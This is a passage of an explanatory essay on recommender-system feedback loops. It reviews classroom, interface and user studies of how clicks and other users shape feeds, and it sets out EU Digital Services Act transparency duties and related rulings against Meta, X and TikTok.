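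The teaching was also better than most schools could expect. The researcher who led the workshops had experience as a primary school teacher and had already worked with the same pupils in the project's 2023 lessons. Knowing the pupils may have made the new material easier to teach. They evidently hadn't learned about collaborative filtering in the earlier lessons, since so few could describe it at the start.

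The significance tests treat each pupil as a separate piece of evidence, but pupils in one class share a teacher, a discussion and a map. Suppose a tenth of the variation in pupils' progress depended on which class they were in (an invented figure). With about 17 participants per class, the usual correction divides the sample size by

1 + (17.4 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.64

so 209 pupils would carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. The larger gains would probably survive that, but smaller differences would be less certain.

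A better trial would randomly assign whole classes to two versions of the lesson. Both would include the game, the feed, each pupil's own log and profile, and the same presentation, but only one would show the map and the recommendations that came from classmates. If pupils in that version wrote better answers about other users' influence, researchers could attribute the difference to the shared data. Khan and colleagues' small study of a diagram built from one person's data can't serve as the comparison group, because its participants were older, looked at the diagram on their own and answered different questions.

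Even that trial would not test the fifth level unless it added new questions. The 2024 study could not show whether pupils noticed changes in their own tastes, because Jarmo is fictional and so were many of the profiles. A child could explain Jarmo's feed perfectly and still be certain that TikTok had never changed what they enjoy. Two hours with a feed of stock pictures also gave pupils' tastes little time to change.

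### A simplified model that pupils may take literally

Pope and colleagues warn that pupils may take Somekone for a true picture of real platforms and come away with something like a new folk theory. Hashtags are a likely source of confusion, because Somekone displays each profile as a cloud of hashtags and places pupils on the map by the topics they engage with. Real collaborative filtering can work without any labels, and Pope and colleagues say the tool teaches this, but the hashtag cloud is the largest thing on the screen. It might well have confirmed the belief of one teenager in Khan and colleagues' study, who already thought that Instagram tracked people through the hashtags on posts.

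Relying on labels is practical because it takes a lot of interaction data to work out which pictures are related from who engaged with them, and one class produces very little in an hour. The classroom feed therefore probably depends more on labels, and less on other people's behaviour, than a large platform's feed does.

Pupils also contribute unequal amounts of data. The researchers analysed the logs of all 209 pupils and found one group that liked, shared, followed and commented a lot, another that was selective and mostly commented, and a third that did little except browse. The most active pupils presumably had the most influence on their classmates' feeds. Pope and colleagues don't compare the groups' test answers, so it's unclear whether these pupils also learned more about that influence.

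### What happened after the 2024 lessons

The researchers tested pupils again six months later. *How AI shapes your feed*, the Raspberry Pi Foundation's account of a seminar given by two of them, reports that the improvements had generally lasted, especially in pupils' understanding of the data that platforms collect. It gives no figures and reports only "some" improvement in understanding recommendations, so the evidence for lasting learning is weakest for the part of the lessons that involves other users.

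Somekone has since spread beyond Finland. It is free to use in Finnish, English, German and French, though the foundation says the teaching materials exist only in Finnish. The Czech curriculum project AI dětem ("AI for Children") has a 45-minute lesson for ages 13 to 18, *Recommendation Systems on Social Media*, with slides that direct pupils to the app. The lesson is less than a quarter of the teaching time in the Finnish study, so the Finnish results are a poor guide to what those pupils will learn.

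The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that promotes computing education, also has a unit called *AI and Social Media (8-12)*, written with Digital Moment. It includes a classroom simulation in which pupils watch a feed change in response to their actions. The objectives of *Lesson 1: Exploring Social Media* are to identify patterns in a feed and explain how social media systems collect and use data. Neither objective mentions other users, so a class could meet both without getting past the second level.

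A class can also simulate a recommender without an app. In Actua's *Ethical Algorithms* (2025), a one-hour Canadian activity for ages 14 to 18, pupils act as the algorithm and use cards to see how it sorts users into clusters. Sorting by hand may make the rule easier to remember. Pope and colleagues argue that lessons without computers give a good overview but can't show how automation and scale change things. Somekone provides the automation but only limited scale, since its developers recommend no more than about 30 users at once to keep the map readable.

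### Thirty classmates and a platform of millions

A small class is useful for teaching because pupils can ask each other about the recommendations they get. When a strange picture turns up in Aino's feed, she can see on the map that Leo is close by and ask him whether he liked it. The people behind a real recommendation are strangers she can't ask. Even on Social Mirror's map of about 900 Twitter accounts, users searched for their own dot among people they mostly didn't know.

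Recognising classmates on the Somekone map could also mislead pupils about how recommendations work. The Raspberry Pi Foundation reports that friendship groups often show up on the map because pupils who sit together engage with the same pictures. A pupil might conclude that recommendations depend on friendship, when collaborative filtering needs only people with similar records. There is little sign that this happened on a large scale in the 2024 answers, since the share of pupils who explained recommendations through following, sharing and other contact barely changed. Those explanations are also partly right for Instagram.

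The clusters are ambiguous in a second way. Two friends' profiles may converge because the software gave them similar pictures, or because one of them laughed at a picture of a llama and the other went looking for it. Distance made direct copying unlikely in the field experiment where clicks in some countries changed feeds in others, but students in a classroom can hear each other react. The map doesn't show which cause was responsible, so a teacher who says "look, the algorithm has brought you together" may be crediting the algorithm with a similarity that came from students sitting together.

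The test asked about Instagram, so the pupils who described similar users had applied what they learned to a real platform, which is some evidence of transfer. But "people like Jarmo watch it too" is an equally good answer for a platform with 30 users and one with three billion, and the question didn't require pupils to think about the difference in scale.

The difference matters most for a person's influence on others. If a recommendation depends on the ten most similar users in a class, one classmate's like is a tenth of the evidence, but on a platform that uses 100,000 people with similar records, it is a hundred-thousandth, and removing it would have no noticeable effect. Pupils who have seen a single like rearrange a classmate's feed could easily overestimate the effect of their own likes on TikTok and underestimate the combined effect of 100,000 people making the same choice.

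A simulator could show both. It might add 10,000 artificial users to the class map, let Leo like his cat pictures again, and have a tenth of the artificial users do the same. Aino's feed would hardly change in response to Leo alone, but it would change when the others joined in. The test could then have students predict what would happen to Jarmo's recommendations if one similar user left Instagram, and if half of the similar users did.

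## Showing people what their own clicks change

A person who taps "like" may change their own feed and, alone or together with many others, the feeds of strangers. A display of a person's own influence could show any of these effects, but most of those researchers have tested show only changes to the person's own recommendations.

### How far one rating travels

A simple form of collaborative filtering makes the arithmetic easy to follow. To predict how Ines will rate a film, the software finds her neighbours, meaning people with similar records who have already rated it, and calculates

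predicted rating = a + [w₁(r₁ − m₁) + w₂(r₂ − m₂) + …] / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here a is Ines's average rating, r₁ is one neighbour's rating of the film, and m₁ is that neighbour's average. The weight w₁ is larger when the neighbour's record is closer to hers. Subtracting the averages allows for people who give nearly everything four stars.

Suppose Ines's average rating is 3.5 and her 20 equally weighted neighbours rated the film, on average, half a star above their own averages, so her predicted rating is 4.0. Then Tom, one of the 20, changes his rating from one star above his average to one star below it. The sum of the neighbours' differences from their averages falls by two, so the prediction falls by 2/20, or 0.1, to 3.9.

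Whether Ines sees any difference depends on the predictions for her other films. If the next film on her list has a prediction of 3.95, Tom has changed what she sees first. If it has 3.7, the order stays the same, and four neighbours would have to do what Tom did for the films to swap places. Most single ratings therefore don't change the order of a stranger's list, but occasionally one does.

When Ines adds a rating of her own, her average changes, which shifts all her predictions equally without changing their order. But the rating also changes which users count as similar to her, and using different neighbours can reorder the whole list.

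Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015), in *Hypothetical Recommendation*, built an interface around an algorithm of this kind. Its three columns showed the films a person had rated, the similar users and the recommendations. Clicking on a film drew lines from it through the similar users to the recommendations that depended on it. Participants imported old profiles from services such as Netflix, then added, deleted or re-rated films. Some saw new recommendations after every change, while the others edited without seeing any.

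The researchers analysed data from 129 people. Those who saw the updates thought their recommendations had become 16% more accurate (p = 0.075), although the average error hadn't changed. The others reported almost no improvement. Watching a list change may lead people to overrate what their effort achieved. But it also seems to have helped some of them find mistakes. In a subgroup of 21 people who saw updates, each film they deleted improved accuracy by an estimated 4% or more, probably because they could trace a bad recommendation back to the film that caused it.

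The middle column showed similar users, which is unusual for a display of a person's own influence. Schaffer and colleagues asked participants about satisfaction, trust and accuracy, but not about what role they thought the similar users played.

### The fewest actions that would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a person to get another result. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to recommendations by finding the smallest set of a user's past actions, such as ratings and reviews, whose removal would put a different item at the top.

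The recommender uses a network that links people to the items they have rated or reviewed, and items to their categories. A random walk starts at the user and follows links, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping back to the start. The recommender then suggests the item the walk reaches most often, among those the user doesn't already have.

To explain a recommendation, PRINCE calculates how much more each of the user's actions supports the recommended item than a rival item. In the researchers' small example, the user has two actions, with values of 0.095 and −0.022. The total is 0.073, so the recommended item ranks above the rival. Without the first action, the total would be −0.022 and the rival would rank higher, so that action is the explanation. When there are more actions, the method removes them from the largest value down until the total is no longer positive. It repeats this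 for every rival and uses the smallest set of removed actions as the explanation. Trying every combination would be impractical, since 50 actions have about a quadrillion combinations.

The average explanation contained 3.4 actions for 500 Amazon users, with alternative recommendations drawn from each person's top five items. It contained 1.7 actions for 500 users of Goodreads, a site for rating books. One Amazon user was recommended a baby stroller because they had rated a nursery storage unit highly. Without that rating, the top recommendation would have been a television streaming stick.

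An older method explained why the same stroller was recommended by tracing a path through another customer. The user had rated a men's hair paste highly, and so had somebody else who liked the stroller. PRINCE deliberately leaves other customers out of its explanations, although its walker passes through their ratings too. Ghazimatin and colleagues argue that naming other customers invades their privacy, and that a user can't change what other people did. Most people seem to agree. In a survey of 500 online workers, 70% found explanations based on the user's own actions more useful, and about 75% were uneasy about explanations exposing them to others.

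Bilgic and Mooney's book experiment also favoured explanations that pointed to a person's own ratings, but a useful explanation doesn't necessarily help someone recognise a loop. One worker who rated the older method's explanations wrote, "It's weird to be given recommendations based on other people." The worker had just come across the fact that other people's behaviour feeds the selection, which is the third level of recognition. A PRINCE explanation would have hidden it. A count might get round the privacy problem, because a message like "Your rating of the storage unit matched you with 340 parents, and 90 of them liked this stroller" identifies nobody.

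PRINCE also removes an action without removing the later actions it led to. Suppose the rating for the storage unit led Amazon to recommend a baby's drinking bottle, which the user then bought and rated. PRINCE can delete the first rating, but it keeps the second, which might never have happened without the first. The explanation is correct for the current ranking, but it can understate how much an early click mattered over a year.

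### Previewing a like

*The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues, 2020) tested a display that previews how a click would change recommendations, whereas PRINCE explains existing ones. Participants had five minutes to pick articles to read on a flight, from a collection of 684 about household tips and productivity. A side panel recommended four articles based on what they had liked. In the preview version, hovering over a "like" button showed how the panel would change if they clicked it. In other versions, the panel changed right after a like, after every third like, or not at all. Some versions also marked new articles in yellow and crossed out those about to disappear.

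Eleven employees of a large technology company tried several versions in the laboratory. Eight preferred the preview, and nine preferred seeing the changes highlighted. They said highlighting made it clear that something had happened and what it was. These comments are the evidence that the display made the system more transparent. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could explain the recommender afterwards.

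The larger online experiment measured the behaviour of 567 valid participants divided among seven versions. After holding the pointer over "like" for more than a second, people with the preview were less likely to click than people whose panel updated right after each like or after every third one. Schnabel and colleagues describe this as greater selectivity. Some of it may be curiosity, as one laboratory participant said, because hovering in the preview version also showed more articles. The total number of likes was about the same with the preview as with instant updates or no updates, so the preview changed how often a long hover led to a like but did not clearly make people like fewer things.

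People clicked "like" far more when their panel changed only after every third like, averaging 7.5 and 8.5 likes in the two delayed versions against about 4.8 with instant updates. Laboratory participants explained that they were trying to make the list move, so the extra likes did not reflect greater enjoyment of the articles. Most large platforms don't respond instantly to a like either, so some of the likes they collect may be attempts to get a response.

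The recommender in this experiment matched articles by their text and used only the participant's own likes. From its previews, participants could learn that their own behaviour affects what it selects, which is the second level of recognition, but the previews contained nothing about other people.

### Labelling the items that are there to learn from

Recommenders sometimes show items to test whether a person likes them, which engineers call exploration. Somebody who has never seen an article about beekeeping might eventually get one this way. Platforms usually mix these items in with the rest without labelling them.

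Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, compared two film recommendation interfaces, one that hid random films among the recommendations and one that labelled them. Ninety-four online workers each chose a film to watch with one interface, then repeated the task with the other. In the hidden version, 40% of the films in two recommendation panels were random. The open version put all the random films in their own panel, headed "Random movies".

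| | Hidden | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with random films | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| Interactions with recommended films | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| "I understood why" the recommended films were there (0 to 4) | 3.09 | 3.31 |
| "This recommender system can be trusted" (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 3.17 |
| Overall satisfaction (0 to 4) | 3.01 | 3.30 |

Companies that hide exploration because they expect people to ignore labelled items may be wrong, at least when people are browsing for a film. The gain in understanding is harder to interpret, because the labelled version also kept random films out of the recommendation list. Several people complained that the suggestions in the hidden version looked random, and 40% of those suggestions were random. A list without odd films is easier to make sense of, with or without a label. Kim could have separated the effect of the label from that of the cleaner list by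 leaving the random films in the list and putting a small mark on each.

The films were labelled as random, but the label didn't mention that the system would learn from clicks on them. Participants therefore learned how the software had picked the films, but not necessarily how it would use their responses.

### What people already do without a display

Many people already know, without an interface telling them, that their clicks affect what they are recommended. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to steer later recommendations. They built a music player and analysed data from 657 of the 750 people they recruited. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give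 more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new.

The player actually chose every song at random, so both groups heard the same kind of music and had no reason to enjoy it differently. Yet people told about likes gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. An engineer comparing the two logs might conclude that the first group had much stronger opinions about music.

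Some participants may have taken the description as an instruction. Cen and colleagues think this can't explain everything, and their best evidence comes from another part of the experiment, where they told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped more songs within five seconds and made more use of the player's other buttons, which nobody had mentioned to them. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the system faster. People over 35 adapted as well as younger ones.

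In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did this kind of thing in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked so as not to get too many of them, and others browsed privately or kept separate accounts for different moods.

Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, found similar habits in interviews with 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu. They call an ordinary action "intentional implicit feedback" when people do it partly as a signal to the recommender. Twenty people ignored posts or swiped past them for this reason, and 19 ran searches to bring in new material. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another, in one case to let the recommender "cool down".

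People's feeds didn't always match what they searched for. One woman had searched many times for an anime series called *Haikyuu!!*. When she moved on to another series and searched for that, merchandise for the old one kept filling her feed. Another user looked up examination centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious.

One participant was also thinking about other people's feeds. She swiped past posts instead of pressing "Not interested" because she believed that if many people pressed the button, a post might not reach those who needed it. She may or may not have been right about how the platform treats the two actions, but she had reached the third level of recognition without any display.

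People like her are probably in the minority. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) asked 100 online participants about their own recommendations and other people's.

| Number out of 100 who | Own recommendations | Other people's |
|---|---|---|
| Thought their actions affected them | 92 | 57 |
| Had interacted with something on purpose to change them | 68 | 20 |
| Had avoided something on purpose to change them | 62 | 20 |

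Another 28 were unsure whether they affected other people's recommendations. Altogether, 32 had acted or held back to influence others. One had liked, shared and saved a stranger's fundraising video to help it spread, and another had left a sensational news post alone so that fewer people would see it. The figure of 57 may be too high, because asking the question suggests the idea. In the Finnish classrooms, many more pupils agreed that other users matter than could explain how.

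### What a group can do that one person can't

TikTok users have organised campaigns to interact with posts or authors that they think the algorithm neglects. Fedorova and colleagues model when this should work. Their recommender breaks a table of ratings into patterns of taste, each with a strength. It can't learn everything about everybody, so it keeps only the patterns stronger than some cutoff.

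In an invented example with two films, a thousand people give the popular one a score of 5 and have no interest in the other, while four people give only the niche film a 5. The strength of the niche pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared scores, √(4 × 25) = 10. If the cutoff is 15, the recommender drops the pattern and offers those four people the popular film.

Some of the thousand help by giving the niche film a 3. If one person does it, the strength rises to √(100 + 9) = 10.4, and the four see no change. With 14 helpers it rises to 14.97, after a small correction because the helpers also rated the popular film. With 15 it reaches 15.26, and the four get the film they wanted. The helpers still get the popular film because they scored it higher. If they had given the niche film more than a 5, the recommender would have started offering it to them.

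In this example, the first 14 ratings had no effect and only the fifteenth produced a change, although all 15 people did the same thing. An own-influence display would have accurately shown each of the first 14 that their rating had no effect, which would have discouraged the people the campaign depended on. A counter reading "14 ratings so far, about 15 needed" would describe their position better. Fedorova and colleagues give a procedure for calculating how strongly a group needs to rate an item, but it relies on facts about the whole ratings table that users would have to estimate.

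They also simulated a campaign using records from 85,238 Goodreads users and a recommender based on a language model. In the simulation, 80% of the readers of popular books gave extra interactions to ten little-known young-adult fiction writers. Before the campaign, the recommender picked Allan Stratton's book for two of the 21 test readers who had shelved it. Afterwards it picked the book for all 21, and overall accuracy hardly changed. No real campaign could count on such a large share of readers, but the researchers expect smaller numbers would still work. They point out that the platform may gain from such a protest, because the extra clicks count as engagement.

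### When people click to steer

Some FeedVis participants had begun liking posts just to keep a friend in their feed. A display meant to reveal one feedback loop could therefore create another, in which the recommender learns from clicks that were meant to steer it. Cen and colleagues warn that such clicks can mislead platforms, because data a platform collects under one algorithm may not show how people would behave under a different one.

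Suppose the person in the earlier two-topic example, who clicks on 60% of A items and 40% of B items, wants A to stay at 60% of her feed. She has noticed that clicking on A brings more of it, so she skips a third of the A items she wants to open. She now clicks on 40% of the items in each topic, which keeps A at 60% of her feed but makes her look as if she likes both topics equally. If the company then introduces a fairer recommender that divides clicks by showings, it will split her feed evenly. To return A to 60%, she must again click on every A item she wants to open, but nobody has told her that the rule has changed.

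One reply is that her clicks were truthful, because she did want a feed with 60% A and could only show this by skipping some of it. Cen and colleagues distinguish people like her from applicants who game a loan decision, because she is helping the system give her what she wants. Her considered choices may even be better evidence of what she wants than unthinking ones. The woman who compared YouTube to junk food had clicked sincerely on thousands of videos and was unhappy with the result. Deliberate clicks are more likely than automatic ones to reflect what Ashton and Franklin call meta-preferences.

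This reply is convincing for people who know how the recommender works, but most people are guessing. Cen and colleagues' participants carefully adjusted their behaviour to suit an algorithm that wasn't choosing their songs, and the people who clicked "like" to force an update were expressing impatience more than a considered wish. Previews help because they show people the actual next list, so nobody has to guess it. A separate control for "more of this" or "less of this", which some commercial feeds offer, would also help, because people could use it to steer their recommendations and leave their ordinary clicks as evidence of what they enjoyed.

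Readers who campaign for a neglected author may sincerely want, after reflection, for others to find the book, but the recommender records their clicks as a sign that they want it themselves. Fedorova and colleagues note that bots also interact with content to change other people's feeds, and a log of clicks doesn't record the motive.

### One step ahead

Previews work well for teaching the second level of recognition. They can also teach the third if they include other users, as Schaffer and colleagues' display did. They mostly can't teach the fourth, that effects build up over time, because a preview shows only the next step. In the two-topic example, no single preview would show that topic A is heading for 98% of the feed.

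A longer forecast could show people the feedback loop: "If you keep clicking as you did this week, this topic will fill nearly all of your feed by the tenth update." Making this forecast requires only the person's click rates and the recommender's rule. It would be wrong quite often, since it assumes that the person's taste and everyone else's behaviour stay the same. A forecast that included changes in taste would need a model like Carroll and colleagues', which was fairly unreliable about the size of such changes.

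A longer trial would give people time to notice the build-up themselves. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran a film and television recommender with 22 participants for 53 days. It kept each person's viewing history on their own device and pooled only the resulting adjustments to a shared model. Participants could immediately see how their clicks changed the list, and could switch between personalised and more varied recommendations. They changed settings 248 times. One wrote that turning on learning from their history had made the recommendations easier to understand, and another noticed better genres by the second session. Participants could also turn off the shared learning, which could have shown them directly what other people's data added to their lists, but Slokom and Bellogin report no results on that.

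The remarks are encouraging, but they describe a list that improved over a session or two. The researchers didn't test what people understood about longer-term effects, or whether anyone's taste changed during the seven weeks. They could have checked for changes in taste by including a panel of random films like Kim's. Its contents don't depend on earlier clicks, so comparing a person's picks from it in the first and last weeks would show whether their choices had changed. They would need a comparison group to tell whether the recommender caused the change.

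## What platforms tell their users, and what EU law requires

Researchers built the previews and network diagrams in those experiments for a few hundred people at a time. Users of commercial feeds see much less. They can usually read a short explanation of why they were shown a post, look through their own past activity and change some settings.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, sets the minimum that companies must tell users about their recommenders. It also gives regulators and approved researchers access to data that users do not see.

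### Reasons, histories and lists of topics

Facebook and TikTok offer notices explaining why a post appeared. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, point out that these notices give only broad categories. The notices don't show how much each category counted, or what happens to the feed when the user changes a setting.

TikTok's version, "Why this video", does refer to other users. When the company introduced it in December 2022, one of the reasons it could show was that a video was popular in the viewer's region. This is the simplest form of the third level of recognition, but it doesn't tell viewers that people with records like theirs watched the video.

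Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which Meta launched in the United States in December 2025, lists the topics Instagram has inferred a person likes in Reels, its short videos. Users can ask for more or less of a topic. Someone who finds "horror films" on the list can remove it, but the list doesn't show whose viewing led Instagram to follow one horror video with another.

YouTube and Facebook also let people edit or delete their activity history. According to Wu and colleagues, most platforms show such a history but don't connect the actions in it to later changes in the feed.

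| Feature | Own profile | Own influence on the feed | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why you see this" notices | Broad categories | A general statement at most | Sometimes, as general popularity |
| "Your Algorithm" | A list of topics | Editing a topic changes later videos | Nothing |
| Activity history | Past actions, but not what the software inferred | Nothing | Nothing |

Wu and colleagues went further in a mock-up of TikTok, which includes a "Data Diary" listing how recent searches, skips and follows changed the app's recommendations over a period such as three months. Users can adjust how much each kind of data counts with sliders, including one for friends' activity and the profiles of similar users. The 19 people who tried the mock-up said these features helped them understand how their actions affected the recommendations. However, they tried it in a single session and didn't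 see their own feeds change over three months.

### A written explanation and a second feed

Article 27 of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) requires online platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. Small companies are exempt.

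A platform could probably meet this duty with a few sentences such as "We rank videos mainly by how long we expect you to watch them. We estimate this from your viewing and from the viewing of people with similar histories." These sentences cover the second and third levels of recognition. But Article 27 doesn't require figures, and a list of criteria describes only how the software makes one ranking. In the earlier two-topic example, "we show you more of what you click" would accurately describe the recommender, but few readers would work out from it that a 60% preference leads to a feed with 98% of one topic.

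For each recommender, Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person. Very large platforms are those that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The wording in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* includes very large search engines too. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of these search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

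Turning off profiling doesn't necessarily take a person out of the feedback loop. A chronological feed would satisfy Article 38, but it seems that a feed ranking posts by total likes would too, since it requires no profile of the viewer. The Music Lab's ordered list worked this way, and it made popular songs even more popular.

### Making the choice last

Until this year, Facebook and Instagram returned users who had chosen the unprofiled feed to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta over this in September 2025, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta a few weeks later. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that making people choose again each time "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

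The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to find. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who had to wait until at least mid-March.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days at €100,000 a day. By the time of the appeal, Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the law, though it plans to contest it in separate proceedings. The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's complaints, that people wouldn't realise the small arrow beside "For You" on Instagram opens a menu with the other feed. The judges thought it plausible that people know what such arrows do, which a short usability test could have checked.

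Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds, and Fabbri notes that a ruling in its favour could bring back the version of the feed that the rest of the EU has. In *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced that it would examine whether the apps manipulate people away from the unprofiled feed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) had already advised platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling.

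A lasting choice of feed makes it easier for users to notice what a recommender does. Dutch users can now spend a month on each feed and compare them, which was difficult when they could leave the profiled feed for only one session. The comparison would show them how the feeds differ, but not whether the profiled one had changed their taste, because a feed's influence can persist after a person leaves it, as in the experiment on X.

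Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people use these options. In August 2025, the Commission's enforcement team invited bids for research on how often users switch feeds or adjust their recommendations.

### Who receives data about groups of users

The DSA gives the fullest data to the people furthest from the feed.

| Who | What they receive | Data about groups of users |
|---|---|---|
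| Ordinary users | Main parameters and options | None required |
| Anyone | A public archive of adverts on very large platforms | How many people each advert reached |
| Researchers without commercial interests | Data already public on the platform, in bulk | Whatever the platform displays, such as like counts |
| Vetted researchers | Non-public data for an approved project | Yes, within the project's limits |
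| Independent auditors | Relevant data and answers to their questions, for a yearly audit | Yes, where relevant |
| Regulators | Data, and explanations of how the company designs and tests its recommenders | Yes |

The archive of adverts is an exception, because anyone can use it to look up how many people a running-shoe advert reached, with figures by country for the groups it targeted. Platforms don't have to publish such figures for an ordinary running video that their recommenders promote, although some display view counts.

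Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to platform data. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator approves each project and sends the request to the platform. The data can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. These histories include items that appeared in the feed but that the user ignored.

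Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no power to assign people to different feeds. They could ask for the results of randomised tests that a platform has already run, which might supply a comparison group. The project must concern a "systemic risk", such as harm to fundamental rights, elections or mental health. A study of whether a music service has given its listeners a taste for jazz would probably not qualify.

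Access to non-public data came fully into effect only in October 2025. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who advised on the process, reports that significant practical barriers remain.

Researchers have struggled to get even public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. One of the three grounds was that X had obstructed researchers. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of their requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the access X offered was equivalent to a package anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

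In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one organisation free access to data for research ahead of the Hungarian elections. In July, the Commission accepted X's promise to give eligible researchers free access and decide on their applications faster. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, welcomes the promise but warns that researchers will have to apply and see what happens.

### What people want to know

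The gap between users and experts might matter more if users want group data. In *This is Transparency to Me*, a study for the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, Luria (2022) asked 30 social media users what a report on recommendation algorithms should contain. They sorted cards by how much they wanted to know about each topic, sketched a report and commented on real privacy policies. Sixteen returned to discuss four designs based on their ideas.

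They cared most about what data a platform collected or inferred about them, what they could control, and how their data moved between companies. They were less interested in the system's goals or who benefited, mostly because they thought they already knew. One said the advertisers and the platform benefit, "so I don't care". They also tended to skip technical explanations.

Luria's participants were also not significantly concerned about what the platform filtered out. This seems to contradict FeedVis, where many people were upset to find posts missing, but people may not know they care about hidden posts until they see some. The FeedVis participants saw actual posts from their own relatives, while Luria's participants saw a card that asked, in general terms, what content they didn't see.

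The study can't show whether people want to know about other users' influence, because none of the 14 cards pictured in it covers the subject. The closest card is about which of a person's own posts other people don't see. The second-round designs were all about a single person's data.

Even so, one design that let people change some of the data about themselves and watch the feed change led a couple of them to think about others. One said it could help people understand that social media can become an echo chamber. Another wanted to see how friends with different political or religious views experienced the world. This is close to asking for a comparison between people, which would show how their feeds differ but not why.

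Participants also liked the designs for reasons that had little to do with understanding. One said a report about their data made them feel safer on the platform "because they are being transparent about it". A company could win that trust with an attractive chart from which people learned nothing about the feedback loop. Luria says the research aimed to find ideas worth designing for, not to test hypotheses, so these responses don't measure what people learned.

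### What a paragraph of explanation can teach

Article 27 relies on written explanations. In *Explanations as Mechanisms for Supporting Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), Rader, Cotter and Cho tested several ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. All of the explanations made people more aware of how the feed worked. They also helped people judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw, but were less effective at helping them judge whether its results were correct or whether it behaved sensibly and consistently.

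This is roughly what to expect from a general description, which can tell people that Facebook ranks posts and uses their clicks. To judge whether the feed showed them the right posts on a given morning, they would need to know which other posts were available, as FeedVis users did.

The experiment also showed people the explanation directly, whereas Article 27 allows platforms to put it in their terms and conditions. Luria's participants called the texts they expected from platforms "vague", "generic" and "gobbledygook industry language". One of the four designs included a short list of the main ways the algorithm chose posts, but people tended to skip it and go to the interactive part. Platforms can therefore meet the legal minimum with the format that people seem least likely to read.

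### Should users see the loop, or should experts find it for them?

A recent case supports leaving the work to experts. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA by failing to deal properly with "rabbit holes". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more similar content the feed recommends. The Commission thinks this repetition can damage people's mental health when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image.

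Someone who is depressed and watching one sad video after another is badly placed to analyse their feed, because they may lack the energy and each video may seem to suit their mood. A regulator can compare thousands of feeds and require the company to change the design for everyone, including people who never look at a chart. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) similarly argues that transparency towards oversight bodies is essential for understanding the combined risks of recommenders.

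TikTok rejects the finding, saying in a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. But those controls are of little use to people who don't realise that their own viewing has shaped their feed.

The first reason to show users the feedback loop is that experts can't settle whether people are glad of a change in their tastes. The Amsterdam court likewise based its ruling on users' autonomy and their freedom to choose how they get information.

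Experts are also slow and depend on the companies they examine. Platforms carry out their own yearly risk assessments and pay for their own audits. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied the first three rounds of these assessments and concluded that they are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form, according to a summary in EDRi's *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?*.

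Users can help start expert investigations too. The Irish investigations of Meta followed complaints as well as the regulator's own reviews. A button that keeps resetting is much easier to complain about than a gradual change in a feed, so regulators may receive few complaints about feedback loops that people can't see.

Measures aimed at users and access for researchers suit different levels of recognition. A platform could show a person how their clicks and similar users affect their feed, and where the feed is heading. Experts have to establish whether the feed has changed what people want, because that takes a comparison group. Verfassungsblog (2023) also discusses both measures, since neither can replace the other.

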